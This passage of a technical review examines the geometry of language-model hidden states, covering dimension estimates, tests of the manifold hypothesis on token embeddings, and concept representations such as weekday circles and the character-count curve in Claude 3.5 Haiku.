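Schulte and Rügamer propose that any reliable estimator's values should never increase across the layers of a Lipschitz network. A correct estimator would fail this test on last-token clouds, because the true dimension in the two-token example rises from 0 to 1.

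A second difficulty is what "true dimension" means for text. Schulte and Rügamer themselves prove that the possible prompts yield only separate points, so the true dimension is exactly zero at every layer. The estimates describe the cloud at the scale of the distances between neighbouring states, and a Lipschitz layer can raise the dimension at that scale. Suppose 10,000 points lie on a ribbon a metre long and a hundredth of a millimetre wide. They are about a tenth of a millimetre apart, so TwoNN returns about 1. If a layer stretches the ribbon's width to ten centimetres, TwoNN returns about 2. The ribbon is two-dimensional throughout, but TwoNN detects the second dimension only after the stretch. Cheng and colleagues had already stressed that the dimension of almost any real system depends on the scale of measurement. A peak at a given scale can be a real change in the cloud's geometry.

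### What may drive the peaks

To find out what affects the estimates, Schulte and Rügamer examined the last-token states of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. The estimates rose in the early layers, as in earlier studies. The distances between states grew with depth, and in the early layers the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which lowers the ratio between them and raises the estimate. For example, if the distances to two neighbours increase from 10 and 11 to 20 and 21, their ratio drops from 1.10 to 1.05, and the estimated dimension roughly doubles from 10 to 20. The ambient dimension and cosine similarity could not explain the rise, since the first is 4,096 at every layer and the second was nearly constant.

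The states also grew longer with depth, in step with the distances between them, and Schulte and Rügamer think this growth probably caused the larger distances. But length alone cannot explain the peaks in the estimates, so something about the directions in which the states spread must also change. Doubling every state would turn distances of 10 and 11 into 20 and 22, which leaves the ratio and the estimate unchanged. In the convolutional networks they tested, an older type of image model than the transformer, the vectors mostly became shorter with depth, yet the estimates still rose in the early layers.

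They therefore measured the entropy of the variances along the cloud's main directions, which is closely related to effective rank. In both language models and image networks, this entropy rose and fell across the layers in much the same way as the nearest-neighbour estimates. They suggest that the peaks reflect how evenly the variance spreads over straight directions. The mid-layer peak that Chun and colleagues found in the participation ratio of Llama 3 fits this explanation. But the explanation cannot hold for every cloud, since in Gupta and Shenk's data the local estimate and the effective rank moved in opposite directions.

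A TwoNN estimate of 40 could come from a curved surface with a few dozen dimensions, or from a cloud with no such surface and most of its variance in somewhat fewer than 100 directions. By a rough calculation, TwoNN returns about 50 for 10,000 points drawn from a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in 100 directions and none in the others. It returns about 400 if the variance is equal in all 4,096 dimensions. The estimates for real states are much lower than 400, so the method's upper limit does not explain them, and the states must be spread far less evenly.

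## Tests of whether the hidden states form a smooth surface

A dimension estimate cannot show that hidden states form a manifold, because it averages over all the points. Suppose half the points lie on a 5-dimensional surface and the rest on a separate 40-dimensional one. The average that TwoNN computes is then (1/5 + 1/40)/2 = 0.1125, and its estimate is the inverse, about 9, which is wrong for both halves. A set can also have the same dimension almost everywhere and still not be a manifold, as with a figure eight, which fails at the point where it crosses itself. A test for a manifold therefore has to examine the neighborhood of each point separately.

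### Counting neighbours at growing distances

Robinson and colleagues devised such a test and applied it to models' token embeddings, the input vectors before any layer adds context. For each token, the test counts how many other tokens lie within a distance r as r increases. On a flat d-dimensional surface, this count grows as rᵈ, so plotting it against r on logarithmic scales gives a straight line with slope d.

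A bend in the line means that the dimension changes with distance, and some bends are harmless. Around a point in the middle of a long ribbon, the count grows with slope 2 until the circle reaches the ribbon's edges, then with slope close to 1. The ribbon is a simple fiber bundle. Its base is the line along its length, and every point of the base has a copy of the same fiber, the short segment across the ribbon. Robinson and colleagues allow for this shape because data often vary mainly along a base, with noise or other fine variation along the fibers. In a fiber bundle, the slope can only fall as the radius grows, from the dimension of the whole to the dimension of the base.

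The slope can also rise. For a point on a balloon's string, just below the knot, it starts at 1 and rises when the growing ball meets the balloon's skin. The test therefore rejects the manifold hypothesis if the slope changes significantly in either direction, and also rejects the fiber bundle hypothesis if that change is an increase.

Both rules hold only for radii below the surface's reach. The reach is the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the surface has a single nearest point on it. A circle's reach is its radius, because the centre is equally close to the whole circle. Two parallel sheets 2 cm apart have a reach of 1 cm. A surface with a large reach doesn't bend sharply or come close to touching itself. In a tightly rolled sheet of paper, a ball wider than the gap between layers includes points from the next layer, so the slope rises even though the paper is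 a manifold.

Robinson and colleagues estimated the reach by inspecting the curves for a random sample of tokens. If the true reach is smaller than their estimate, bending alone may change the slope. A rejection can therefore mean either a singular point, such as a crossing or a junction, or high curvature, and the test does not distinguish between them. Measuring the curvature directly would help, but it is hard to do from the same curves. When Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024), in *The structure of the token space for large language models*, tried their method on points from a flat disc, whose curvature is zero, half of the curvature estimates fell outside the range from −65 to 117.

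Passing the test is uninformative, because some singular points leave the slope unchanged. At the crossing of a figure eight, a small circle contains twice as much of the curve as it would elsewhere, but the count still grows with slope 1. The test detects the crossing only at points a short way along one strand, where the slope rises when the circle meets the other strand. *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) gives another example, a singular point where the slope is close to 2, as it is on an ordinary sheet.

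### Rejections in four models

Robinson and colleagues tested GPT-2, Llemma 7B (a model for mathematics), Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B at a significance level of 0.001. At that level, a token on a smooth surface has a one in a thousand chance of being wrongly rejected.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejections | One in a thousand tokens | Fiber bundle rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 19 |
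| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 0 |

The paper states that its p-values account for multiple testing, but its tests reject the manifold hypothesis about as often as uncorrected tests would by chance. The strongest rejections are more convincing, because the smallest p-value in each model is between about 4 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻⁷ and stays below 0.01 even when multiplied by the number of tokens, a strict correction. One irregular token is enough to rule out a smooth, gently curved surface for the whole vocabulary. For the fiber bundle hypothesis, only GPT-2 has a rejection that survives this correction.

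The list of rejected tokens is harder to interpret. Robinson and colleagues point to words with several meanings or grammatical roles, such as "wins", "affect" and "monitor", but the list also includes "laughable" and "Malaysian". Llemma and Mistral have identical vocabularies, yet their lists share no word in Latin letters. The researchers attribute this to differences in training, but false alarms would produce the same pattern.

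The method also assumes that tokens lie fairly evenly over the surface, as Robinson, Dey and Sweet state, because otherwise a count of tokens is a poor measure of volume. For example, if a point on a flat sheet lies just outside a dense clump, the count jumps when the circle around the point reaches the clump, and the slope rises above 2 even though the sheet has no singular point. Token vectors do form clumps. In GPT-2, the 1,694 tokens that contain a digit mostly lie close together, and their median local dimension was about 16, compared with 498 for all other tokens. Chance cannot explain this gap, but uneven density may account for part of it.

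At short distances, some of the curves do not look like those of a low-dimensional surface. Robinson, Dey and Sweet found that typical tokens in Llemma and Mistral had 100 or more nearest neighbours at almost exactly the same distance, which makes the curve vertical. They suspected an artefact, possibly of rounding, and excluded these neighbours. In the later test, the median small-radius dimension for Llemma was 4,096, the full ambient dimension. Independent random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are also nearly equidistant, so Llemma's input vectors could be close to randomly scattered at this scale. At larger radii, the median dimension was only 11.

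### Whether irregularities reach the output

Irregular input vectors would matter less if the layers smoothed them out. Robinson and colleagues prove a theorem about when this does not happen. It considers prompts of w tokens whose input vectors have ℓ coordinates and lie within some smooth surface of dimension d. An observer records the model's outputs for m tokens of its response. The theorem has two conditions:

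m > 2wd/ℓ and m ≤ w

If both hold, then for a "generic" transformer the map from prompts to recorded outputs is an embedding, meaning it is one-to-one and continuous in both directions. The outputs therefore form a stretched copy of the set of prompts, and any crossing in that set is also present in the outputs.

The factor of 2 arises because a surface generally needs a space with more than twice its own dimension to avoid crossing itself. For example, two curves drawn at random on a page often cross, but two wires placed at random in a room almost always miss each other. The prompts vary in up to wd dimensions and the outputs supply mℓ numbers, so the first condition requires mℓ to exceed 2wd.

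Whether a real model meets the conditions depends on which estimate of d one uses. With the median dimension at small radii, Mistral needs 97 response tokens and Pythia 217, well within the 4,096-token window that the researchers assume. GPT-2 would need 1,038, slightly more than its window of 1,024, and Llemma would need 8,193. With the dimensions estimated at larger radii, all four models qualify, needing between 11 and 38 tokens. But a median is too low, because the surface must contain every token, including the half whose local dimension is above the median. Mistral and Pythia would still qualify at the upper quartile of their small-radius estimates, needing 441 and 471 tokens.

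A larger limitation is the word "generic", which refers to a set that contains the intersection of countably many open, dense sets of smooth functions. A generic property need not hold with probability 1, since a generic set of points on a line can have a total length of zero. Transformers of a given design are also a very small subset of all smooth functions, and all of them could be exceptions. The collisions between repeated tokens in rotary models show that a design can force coincidences that most smooth functions avoid. By contrast, the theorem that different prompts reach different states is about the weights of actual transformers.

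Robinson and colleagues also argue that longer contexts cannot permanently remove the irregularities. They reason that if the set of single tokens is not a manifold, then the set of sequences of w − 1 tokens and the set of sequences of w tokens cannot both be manifolds. Their argument relies on a lemma that if the product of a manifold and another shape is a manifold, the other shape is too. The lemma holds for smooth surfaces inside ordinary space but not for shapes in general. In 1959, R. H. Bing constructed a shape that is not a manifold but whose product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space.

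The researchers predict that irregular tokens make a model's answers unstable, but these results do not show that. An embedding can preserve a crossing in the output even if the output changes gradually along every strand. The researchers leave experiments on how much responses vary to future work.

Robinson, Dey and Kushner (2025), in *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts*, tested whether the geometry of the input vectors can be detected from a model's outputs. They gave Llemma 7B each of its 32,016 tokens as a separate prompt, generated repeated responses of 30 tokens, and estimated the three highest probabilities at each position, which gave 90 numbers per token. The local dimensions estimated from these numbers were close to those of the input vectors at larger radii, with a median of about 10. The bends that suggest irregularities in the input vectors were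 not clearly visible in the outputs, perhaps because of sampling error. The experiment therefore supports the claim that dimension carries over to the outputs, at least for one-token prompts, but not the claim that singular points do.

### The case for a smooth surface in later layers

Results on input vectors do not show whether the states in later layers form a smooth surface. Before the first layer, a model with rotary embeddings has only one possible state per token. Attention then makes the state depend on the context, so each point becomes a cloud of possible states. These clouds could fill the gap around an irregular point or create new irregularities.

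Mabrok accepts that input vectors violate the manifold hypothesis and proposes that the layers create the manifold. The formal version of the hypothesis also requires each layer's manifold to be compact and connected. It is hard to describe how the layers could create such a manifold within this framework, because it treats each layer as a diffeomorphism, a smooth map with a smooth inverse, from one manifold to the next. Such a map cannot turn an irregular set into a manifold or change the dimension. Yet in Mabrok's own measurements, one estimator gives peaks of 23 to 30 dimensions in the middle layers and 11 to 17 dimensions at the end.

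Mabrok ran two sizes each of GPT-2, OPT and Pythia, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on passages from Wikipedia and recorded the hidden states at every position, about 1,800 per layer. Each cloud therefore combines states from several texts, and is not limited to last-token states or to a single prompt.

Mabrok measured curvature in two ways. The first fits a flat subspace to a state's nearest neighbours and computes the share of their variance that lies outside it. This share was around 10⁻⁵, which Mabrok reads as evidence of a surface that is nearly flat locally. But the share depends on the number of neighbours and the dimension of the subspace. Twenty neighbours span at most 19 directions around their mean, so a 19-dimensional subspace would contain all of their variance, whatever shape the states form. Mabrok does not report the same measurement for points that don't lie on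 a surface, which would show how small the method alone can make the share.

The neighbourhoods are also unlikely to be small. If 1,800 points fill a 20-dimensional ball, the nearest neighbour of the centre is typically about two thirds of the way to the edge. The second measurement was how far the fitted subspace rotates between neighbouring states. It stayed bounded across all layers, but any finite set of measurements is bounded, so this is not evidence of smoothness.

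The other main result is that the share of states near the boundaries between tokens grows about linearly with the margin used as the cutoff. The margin is the gap between a state's top two logits. If it grows at or above some minimum rate as a state moves away from a boundary, the share of states with a margin below a small ε should be proportional to ε. In the six models, plotting the logarithm of this share against the logarithm of ε gave slopes of 0.87 to 1.12, close to the predicted value of 1.

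The three-token example shows why a cloud that fills the whole space would produce the same growth. Suppose the states evenly fill the square where h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1. The margin is then |h₁ − h₂|, and the share of states with a margin below ε is 2ε − ε², which is 19% for ε = 0.1 and 9.8% for ε = 0.05. If the states instead lie evenly along a quarter circle of radius 1 in the same corner, the shares are 9.0% and 4.5%. Halving ε roughly halves the share in both cases, even though the square has the full dimension of the space and the arc has only one dimension. Linear growth requires only a steady density of states across the boundaries, so the result is evidence only against a cloud that avoids the boundaries or piles up on them.

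The same growth explains why, in every model, 5% of the states had a margin below about 0.04 to 0.06. Mabrok interprets this as a floor of ambiguity in language that larger models cannot remove. The median margin ranged from 0.49 to 0.64. If the share of states with a margin below ε grows in proportion to ε up to a median of about 0.5, then 5% of states must have a margin below about 0.05.

Mabrok also lists ways the hypothesis could fail. Words with several meanings could create folds or sharp tips, memorised texts could stick out as spikes, and different languages could form separate pieces. Two-dimensional plots of the final states show well-separated clusters, which fits poorly with a connected manifold, but the software that draws such plots can exaggerate gaps. Mabrok suggests estimating the dimension at several radii, since a large change in the estimate would count against a single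 manifold. This check would resemble Robinson and colleagues' slope test, but it would use states that include context.

### Pieces of different dimension

A stratified space is a less restrictive alternative to a manifold. It consists of manifolds of different dimensions, called strata, which meet only along pieces of lower dimension. The balloon on a string is an example whose strata are the skin, the string and the point where they join. Robinson, Dey and Sweet concluded that the input vectors of GPT-2, Llemma and Mistral form such a space.

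Neighbour counts can be evidence against a manifold, but almost never against a stratified space. In *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game*, Curry, Lagasse and colleagues (2025) prove that for any rising curve made of straight segments with whole-number slopes and ending flat, some stratified space has a point with exactly that growth curve.

Curry and colleagues also applied the test to internal states, though not those of a language model. They trained a small transformer to play a game in which an agent collects two coins while avoiding moving spotlights, and studied its states after the first transformer block for about 4,500 game images. They plotted growth curves for eight images. In four, the slope fell and then rose again, which suggests thin "flares" sticking out of a thicker bulk. They judged the curves by eye, without a significance test. Successive game images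 are also very similar, so the states probably form clumps, which can make the slope rise even on a smooth surface.

The main evidence about the last layer of language models comes from Li and Sarwate (2025), in *Unraveling the Localized Latents*. They took 500 texts from each of six sources, including film reviews, tweets and news, and obtained last-layer vectors for them from several models. They then trained a mixture of experts, a set of small models plus a network that sets the weight of each one for a given input. Each of the seven experts rebuilds a vector from between 8 and 32 learned components. Texts from similar sources tended to fall into the same stratum, a part of the space that can have its own dimension. The number of directions needed to capture 75% of a stratum's variance ranged from 2 to 16 in Llama 3.2 1B and from 3 to 12 in a small DeepSeek model.

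These numbers do not test whether the division into strata is real. Li and Sarwate fixed the number of strata at five in advance, so the method would have returned five for any cloud of points. The counts of straight directions measure spread, so a single wire that was straight at one end and coiled at the other would also get different counts at its two ends. The experts' complexity levels do not match the counts. In Llama, the stratum with two directions used an average of 18.4 components, while one with 13 directions used 17.1. In RoBERTa, an older model, all five strata averaged between 19.5 and 20.7. The average over the seven experts is 20, so the method barely distinguished the strata by complexity.

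In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) examined the input vectors of GPT-2 Medium. For each token, they took the 1,200 nearest neighbours and counted the linear directions needed to capture 95% of the variance. In a sample of tokens, the counts ranged from 508 for "56", whose neighbours are mostly other numbers, to 635 for the fragment "oit", whose neighbours have little in common. The researchers conclude that the vectors lie near a lower-dimensional manifold. But a random Gaussian cloud, which has no such manifold, scored 611 on the same measure, so the counts are weak evidence of low dimension.

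The differences between tokens are more informative than the counts themselves. Lee and colleagues found that tokens with relatively low counts in one GPT-2 model tended to have low counts in the others. The same was true within the Llama 3 family, but not within Gemma 2. Agreement between separately trained models is hard to attribute to sampling noise, and it suggests that the surroundings of input vectors vary from token to token. However, a single smooth surface with uneven density or curvature could also produce this variation.

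## Concepts represented as curves and surfaces

The shape of a whole cloud of hidden states is hard to establish because so many things vary between its points. Evidence of curves is much stronger in concept manifolds, where only one thing varies, such as the month or the number of characters in a line.

### Concepts as directions

Much of the research on single concepts starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) split the hypothesis into two claims in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. The first is that the representation of every concept lies along a single line, and the second is that a hidden state is the sum of a few such representations out of a very large number. For example, the state for a text about a snowy evening in Paris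 would be roughly the sum of the directions for snow, evening and Paris, each multiplied by how strongly that concept is present.

A space of 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. If few concepts are present at once, the small overlaps between their directions cause little interference, so a model can represent more concepts than its states have dimensions. Researchers call this superposition, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied it in small networks. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that, under the linear hypothesis, two different concepts can even have almost the same direction, unless the vectors that write and read them all have lengths close to 1.

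The usual tool for finding directions is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train to rewrite each hidden state x as a sum:

x ≈ z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + z₃D₃ + …

The D's are thousands of learned directions, called features, and the z's are nonnegative weights. Training penalises the error of the sum and the number of nonzero weights, so only a small share of the features are active for any one state. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "snow".

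### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues disputed the claim that every concept lies along a line. They looked for representations that need at least two dimensions and do not split into simpler parts. Latitude and longitude might split because they can vary independently, but the two coordinates of a point on a circle cannot, because however we turn the axes, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

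They found such cases by grouping autoencoder features that point in similar directions, rebuilding the hidden states from one group at a time, and plotting the results. In GPT-2 Small, one group's plot showed the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and other groups' plots showed the same pattern for the months and for the years of the 20th century. Days of the week and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B.

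Engels and colleagues also report, based on interventions, that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles for calendar arithmetic. A later paper, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), found that Llama 3.1 8B also represents months on a circle but does not add by moving around it. Asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 in base 10 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same addition mechanism for other tasks. The two findings can both hold, because changing a month's position on the circle changes which month the model starts from, however it then adds.

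It is also doubtful whether the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that phrases for early and late times shift a weekday's state towards the previous or next day, as they would if the arcs between weekdays represented the time of day. *Spokes, not a Ring* reproduced the shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but they were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring weekdays lie 44 to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Most of the variation with clock time was nearly perpendicular to the plane of the circle. Sentences expressing uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", moved the state towards the centre of the circle along the spoke of one of the two days, not onto the arc between them.

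In ordinary web text, states for the same weekday scatter by about 0.65 of the circle's radius. The researchers replaced the weekday at the end of each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven states. The scatter fell to 0.23 of the radius and left seven separate clusters, so most of the original scatter came from context shifting all seven states together. The circle therefore describes the order of seven points, and the researchers found no kind of text that fills the gaps between them. Continuity is unusually hard to show with weekdays because there are only seven of them.

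### Counting characters in a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters so far in a line of text, a quantity with 150 values. Many documents, such as old emails and source code, break their lines at a fixed width. Predicting the next line break requires the number of characters already in the current line, the line width and the length of the next word. The input doesn't include these numbers, because token IDs carry no character counts. When the researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model assigned high probability to line breaks in the right places by the third line.

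Averaging the residual stream after layer 2 over all tokens at each character count from 1 to 150 gives 150 points along a twisting curve. The curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but it takes six straight directions to account for 95% of the variance. A linear formula fitted to the states predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. The formula can do this even though the states don't lie on a straight line, just as height alone gives the number of the step on a spiral staircase.

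Bending the curve through six dimensions keeps all the vectors at similar lengths while still separating counts that are far apart. If the counts instead lay along a straight line from the origin, far enough apart to be distinguishable, the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1, and normalisation would then remove most of the difference. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would require 150 dimensions.

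We can see the benefit by placing 150 counts at equal steps around a closed loop. If the loop is a plain circle, (cos t, sin t), each step turns the vector by 2.4°, and two counts that are 20 apart still have a cosine similarity of 0.67. If we add faster waves,

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, cos 3t, sin 3t)

the similarity at a distance of 20 drops to −0.08, so the counts are much easier to tell apart. This is a shorter version of the 100-dimensional loop that separated intrinsic dimension from effective rank. The price is that similarity no longer falls steadily with distance. It reaches −0.33 for counts 25 apart and returns to 0 for counts 50 apart.

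Gurnee and colleagues saw such ripples in Claude 3.5 Haiku and call them ringing. They show that ripples arise whenever vectors that resemble only their close neighbours are compressed into a few dimensions, because the best approximation keeps the slow waves and drops the fast ones. Regular waves do not fit the real curve exactly, because it is open and its resolution worsens as the count rises, but they explain at most 10% less of its variance than the best possible set of directions.

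### Comparing two counts by rotation

The model keeps the width of the lines in a second curve, at the newline tokens, and has to compare it with the current count. The comparison happens in attention. Each attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies the vector x at the current position by a learned matrix Q and the vector y at an earlier position by another matrix K. The score for that earlier position is the dot product

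Qx · Ky

and the softmax turns the scores into attention weights.

If a single number represented each count, the score would be proportional to the count times the width. It would keep rising as either number grew, so it would not peak when the two were close. Suppose instead that the current count and the line width lie on a circle, at angles a and b. If the head's matrices rotate the count by a fixed angle φ, the score is cos(b − a − φ), which is highest when the width exceeds the count by a fixed amount. On the six-dimensional loop, rotating the three pairs of coordinates by φ, 2φ and 3φ has the same effect, because it slides the whole curve along itself.

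Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work this way. When they passed the vectors for counts and widths through the matrices of such a head, each count lined up with a slightly larger width, which did not happen with a random head in the same layer. This alignment makes the head attend strongly to the previous newline when the current line is about to fill, whatever its width. One head alone cannot determine how many characters remain, because its output is similar for 5 and 17. The model therefore combines several heads with different offsets, and their summed outputs trace a curve in two dimensions where each number of remaining characters has its own position.

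Building the first curve also takes several heads. Each important head in the first layer writes along a nearly straight line, and only their sum is curved. Five of these heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

Near the end of the model, the average states for the space remaining on the line and for the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it does not. Applied to individual states from real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with a score of 0.91, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

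### What the interventions showed

To test whether the model uses the six-dimensional subspace that holds the count, the researchers zeroed the states' components in it at one early layer. The prediction error rose substantially only where the next token was a newline. For comparison, they also removed a random subspace of the same size.

A finer test used a prompt with 42 characters in its last line and "aluminum" as the next word. At the last two tokens, in three neighbouring layers, the researchers subtracted the average state for the true character count and added the average for a different count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, and changing only the six dimensions was enough. Replacing the number of characters remaining in a similar way also shifted the prediction.

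These experiments are good evidence that the subspace carries the count and that the 150 average states represent the counts they come from. They do not test vectors between or beside the averages, so they cannot show that the model needs states to stay on the curve. Individual states also lie only loosely around the curve. Classifiers trained to read the count from single states after layer 1 had a typical error of five characters.

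The researchers also used their account of the mechanism to predict a failure. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to "@@", which marks positions in files that list changes to source code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length drew these heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction of a break. Of 180 two-character strings inserted this way, most lowered the probability of a break only moderately from its original 0.79. The few that lowered it a lot were mostly related to code, and strings that drew more attention away from the newline tended to lower it more.

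### Choosing between candidate shapes

Gurnee and colleagues analyzed one curve in detail. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for comparing many shapes across many models. The prompts describe three people, each with a date, duration or other expression of time, and end with an incomplete sentence such as "The first person that took a bus was".

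The method starts from a proposed shape, which fixes the ideal distance between any two labels. On a line that represents one year, 1 January and 31 December are as far apart as possible, while on a circle they are neighbours. The method then looks for a linear map from the hidden states to three dimensions that reproduces the ideal distances as closely as possible. It measures the remaining error, called stress, on states that it did not use for fitting:

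stress = Σ (mapped distance − ideal distance)² / Σ (ideal distance)²

Tiblias and colleagues compared seven shapes, including lines, circles, semicircles, separate clusters and lines with logarithmic spacing. Calendar dates fitted a circle best in most models. Durations and frequencies, such as "every three weeks", fitted a logarithmic line, on which the step from days to weeks is about as long as the step from weeks to months. The best-fitting shapes were largely the same across Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The logarithmic result is uncertain because, as the researchers note, the durations they chose were already spaced roughly logarithmically.

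The shape can change within one prompt. When the question was who came first, the states formed a circle both at the date and at the end of the prompt. When the same descriptions were followed by a question about who was born in spring, the states formed a circle at the date but separate clusters at the end. This suggests that the model keeps a general representation of the date where the date occurs and carries forward a version that suits the question. However, a circle is not an obvious fit for the first question, because ordering dates within one year needs only a line, and a circle places late December next to early January. The model may therefore have learned the circle from text in general rather than built it for the task.

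A linear map out of thousands of dimensions can produce many shapes, so the method needs a control. In one test on Llama 3.2 3B, each label combined a duration with its starting date, and the proposed shape was a flat sheet. Shuffling the labels raised the stress from about 0.11 to 0.63, so the method does not find a good fit in arbitrary data. Choosing the best shape is harder, because different shapes often had very close scores. The researchers repeated the comparison on 500 random resamples of the results to separate the scores. They suggest that a model may represent one concept with several shapes at once.

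They also added noise to the states at the date token in the first layer. Noise in as few as two of the directions the method found lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This locates the information about dates in a small subspace, but it does not show that the circular arrangement matters, since noise in those directions would obscure the date under any arrangement.

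### How distance along a curve relates to meaning

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) ask when the length of a path along such a curve matches a distance between concepts. They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance between each pair, such as dates and the number of days between them. They assume that each value has its own unit vector, which changes continuously with the value. They also assume that for nearby values, the cosine similarity of the vectors is a smooth decreasing function g of the squared distance d² between the values.

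The result then follows from a short calculation. For two unit vectors v and v′,

|v − v′|² = 2 − 2 cos(v, v′)

Identical values have a similarity of 1, so for a small distance d the similarity is about 1 + g′(0)d², where the slope g′(0) is negative. Substituting this gives

|v − v′| ≈ √(−2g′(0)) × d

The length of each small step along the curve is thus a constant multiple of the matching step between values. The length of any path along the curve is the sum of these steps, so it is the same multiple of the total distance between successive values, even if the curve winds through many dimensions.

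Modell and colleagues tested the prediction on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 Small. The years fell in almost perfect order along the curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were farther apart than earlier ones. The fit became nearly linear, with a correlation of 0.99, when they replaced each year with the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 came out. On this scale, the last ten years of the range cover more than four times the length of the first ten. Dates of the year also fitted well, with a correlation of 0.97, in vectors from an OpenAI model that summarises texts for search. Colours fitted less well.

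These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers adopted the logarithmic scale after the plain one failed, and a flexible enough choice of distance can fit almost any smooth curve. For dates and colours, the match appeared only after they reduced the vectors to a few dimensions. The theorem assumes that similarity falls with distance, and does not explain why a model would learn vectors with that property.

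### Shapes that come from patterns in text

A likely reason is that words for nearby times occur together more often than words for distant ones. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived circles and rippled curves from this fact alone. They began with word embedding models, which are simpler than language models. Such a model gives each word one fixed vector and learns only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. For words i and j, the relevant quantity is approximately

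M = log( P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) )

where P(i, j) is the probability that the two words occur together and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. M is positive for pairs that occur together more often than chance. Earlier work had shown that the learned vectors follow the leading eigenvectors of the table of M, which are its strongest independent patterns.

A made-up table for the four seasons shows how a circle results. Suppose M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones:

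| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Autumn | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Winter | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

One eigenvector of this table has the same value for all four seasons, so it only shifts them together. The next two, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both have an eigenvalue of 0.9. Used as coordinates, they put spring opposite autumn and summer opposite winter, so the seasons lie around a circle in the right order. The last eigenvector, (1, −1, 1, −1), has an eigenvalue of only 0.1 and adds a slight ripple by moving alternate seasons up and down.

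The circle appears because M depends only on how far apart two seasons are. Karkada and colleagues prove that any table with this symmetry has sines and cosines as its eigenvectors. If these waves weaken as their frequency rises, the first two coordinates trace a circle and later coordinates add faster, smaller ripples. For a sequence with two ends, such as historical years, the same reasoning gives an open, rippled curve. The predicted curves closely matched both word vectors the researchers trained on Wikipedia and internal states of large language models.

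This theory only partly supports Modell and colleagues' assumption. Karkada and colleagues found that M falls off roughly exponentially with the time between two words. An exponential has a sharp peak at zero, so similarity at first falls in proportion to d, whereas the theorem requires it to fall in proportion to d². If the vectors keep only the slowest few waves, however, the peak becomes rounded and the assumption holds. This may be one reason Modell and colleagues had to reduce their vectors to a few dimensions before distances matched.

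Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia statistics, and the months (excluding May, which is also a common verb) still formed a circle in word vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The circle survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so such words are enough to place the months. Adding a handful of strongly seasonal words to the months restored the circle, but adding number words did not.

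*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other kinds of symmetry. For example, it derives the circle of fifths in learned vectors for chords from the symmetries of major and minor chords under transposition and inversion.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, reached a similar explanation by studying how a network compresses text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia and trained a small network to compress this record into fewer numbers and then rebuild it. With 1,000 numbers, the vectors for the months formed a circle. Overlap between vectors can cause confusion, but it also helped here, because the presence of "December" in a passage helped the network rebuild "Christmas". When the network had more numbers to use, the vectors for the months became perpendicular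 and the circle disappeared. The circle therefore reflects limited space as well as patterns in text.

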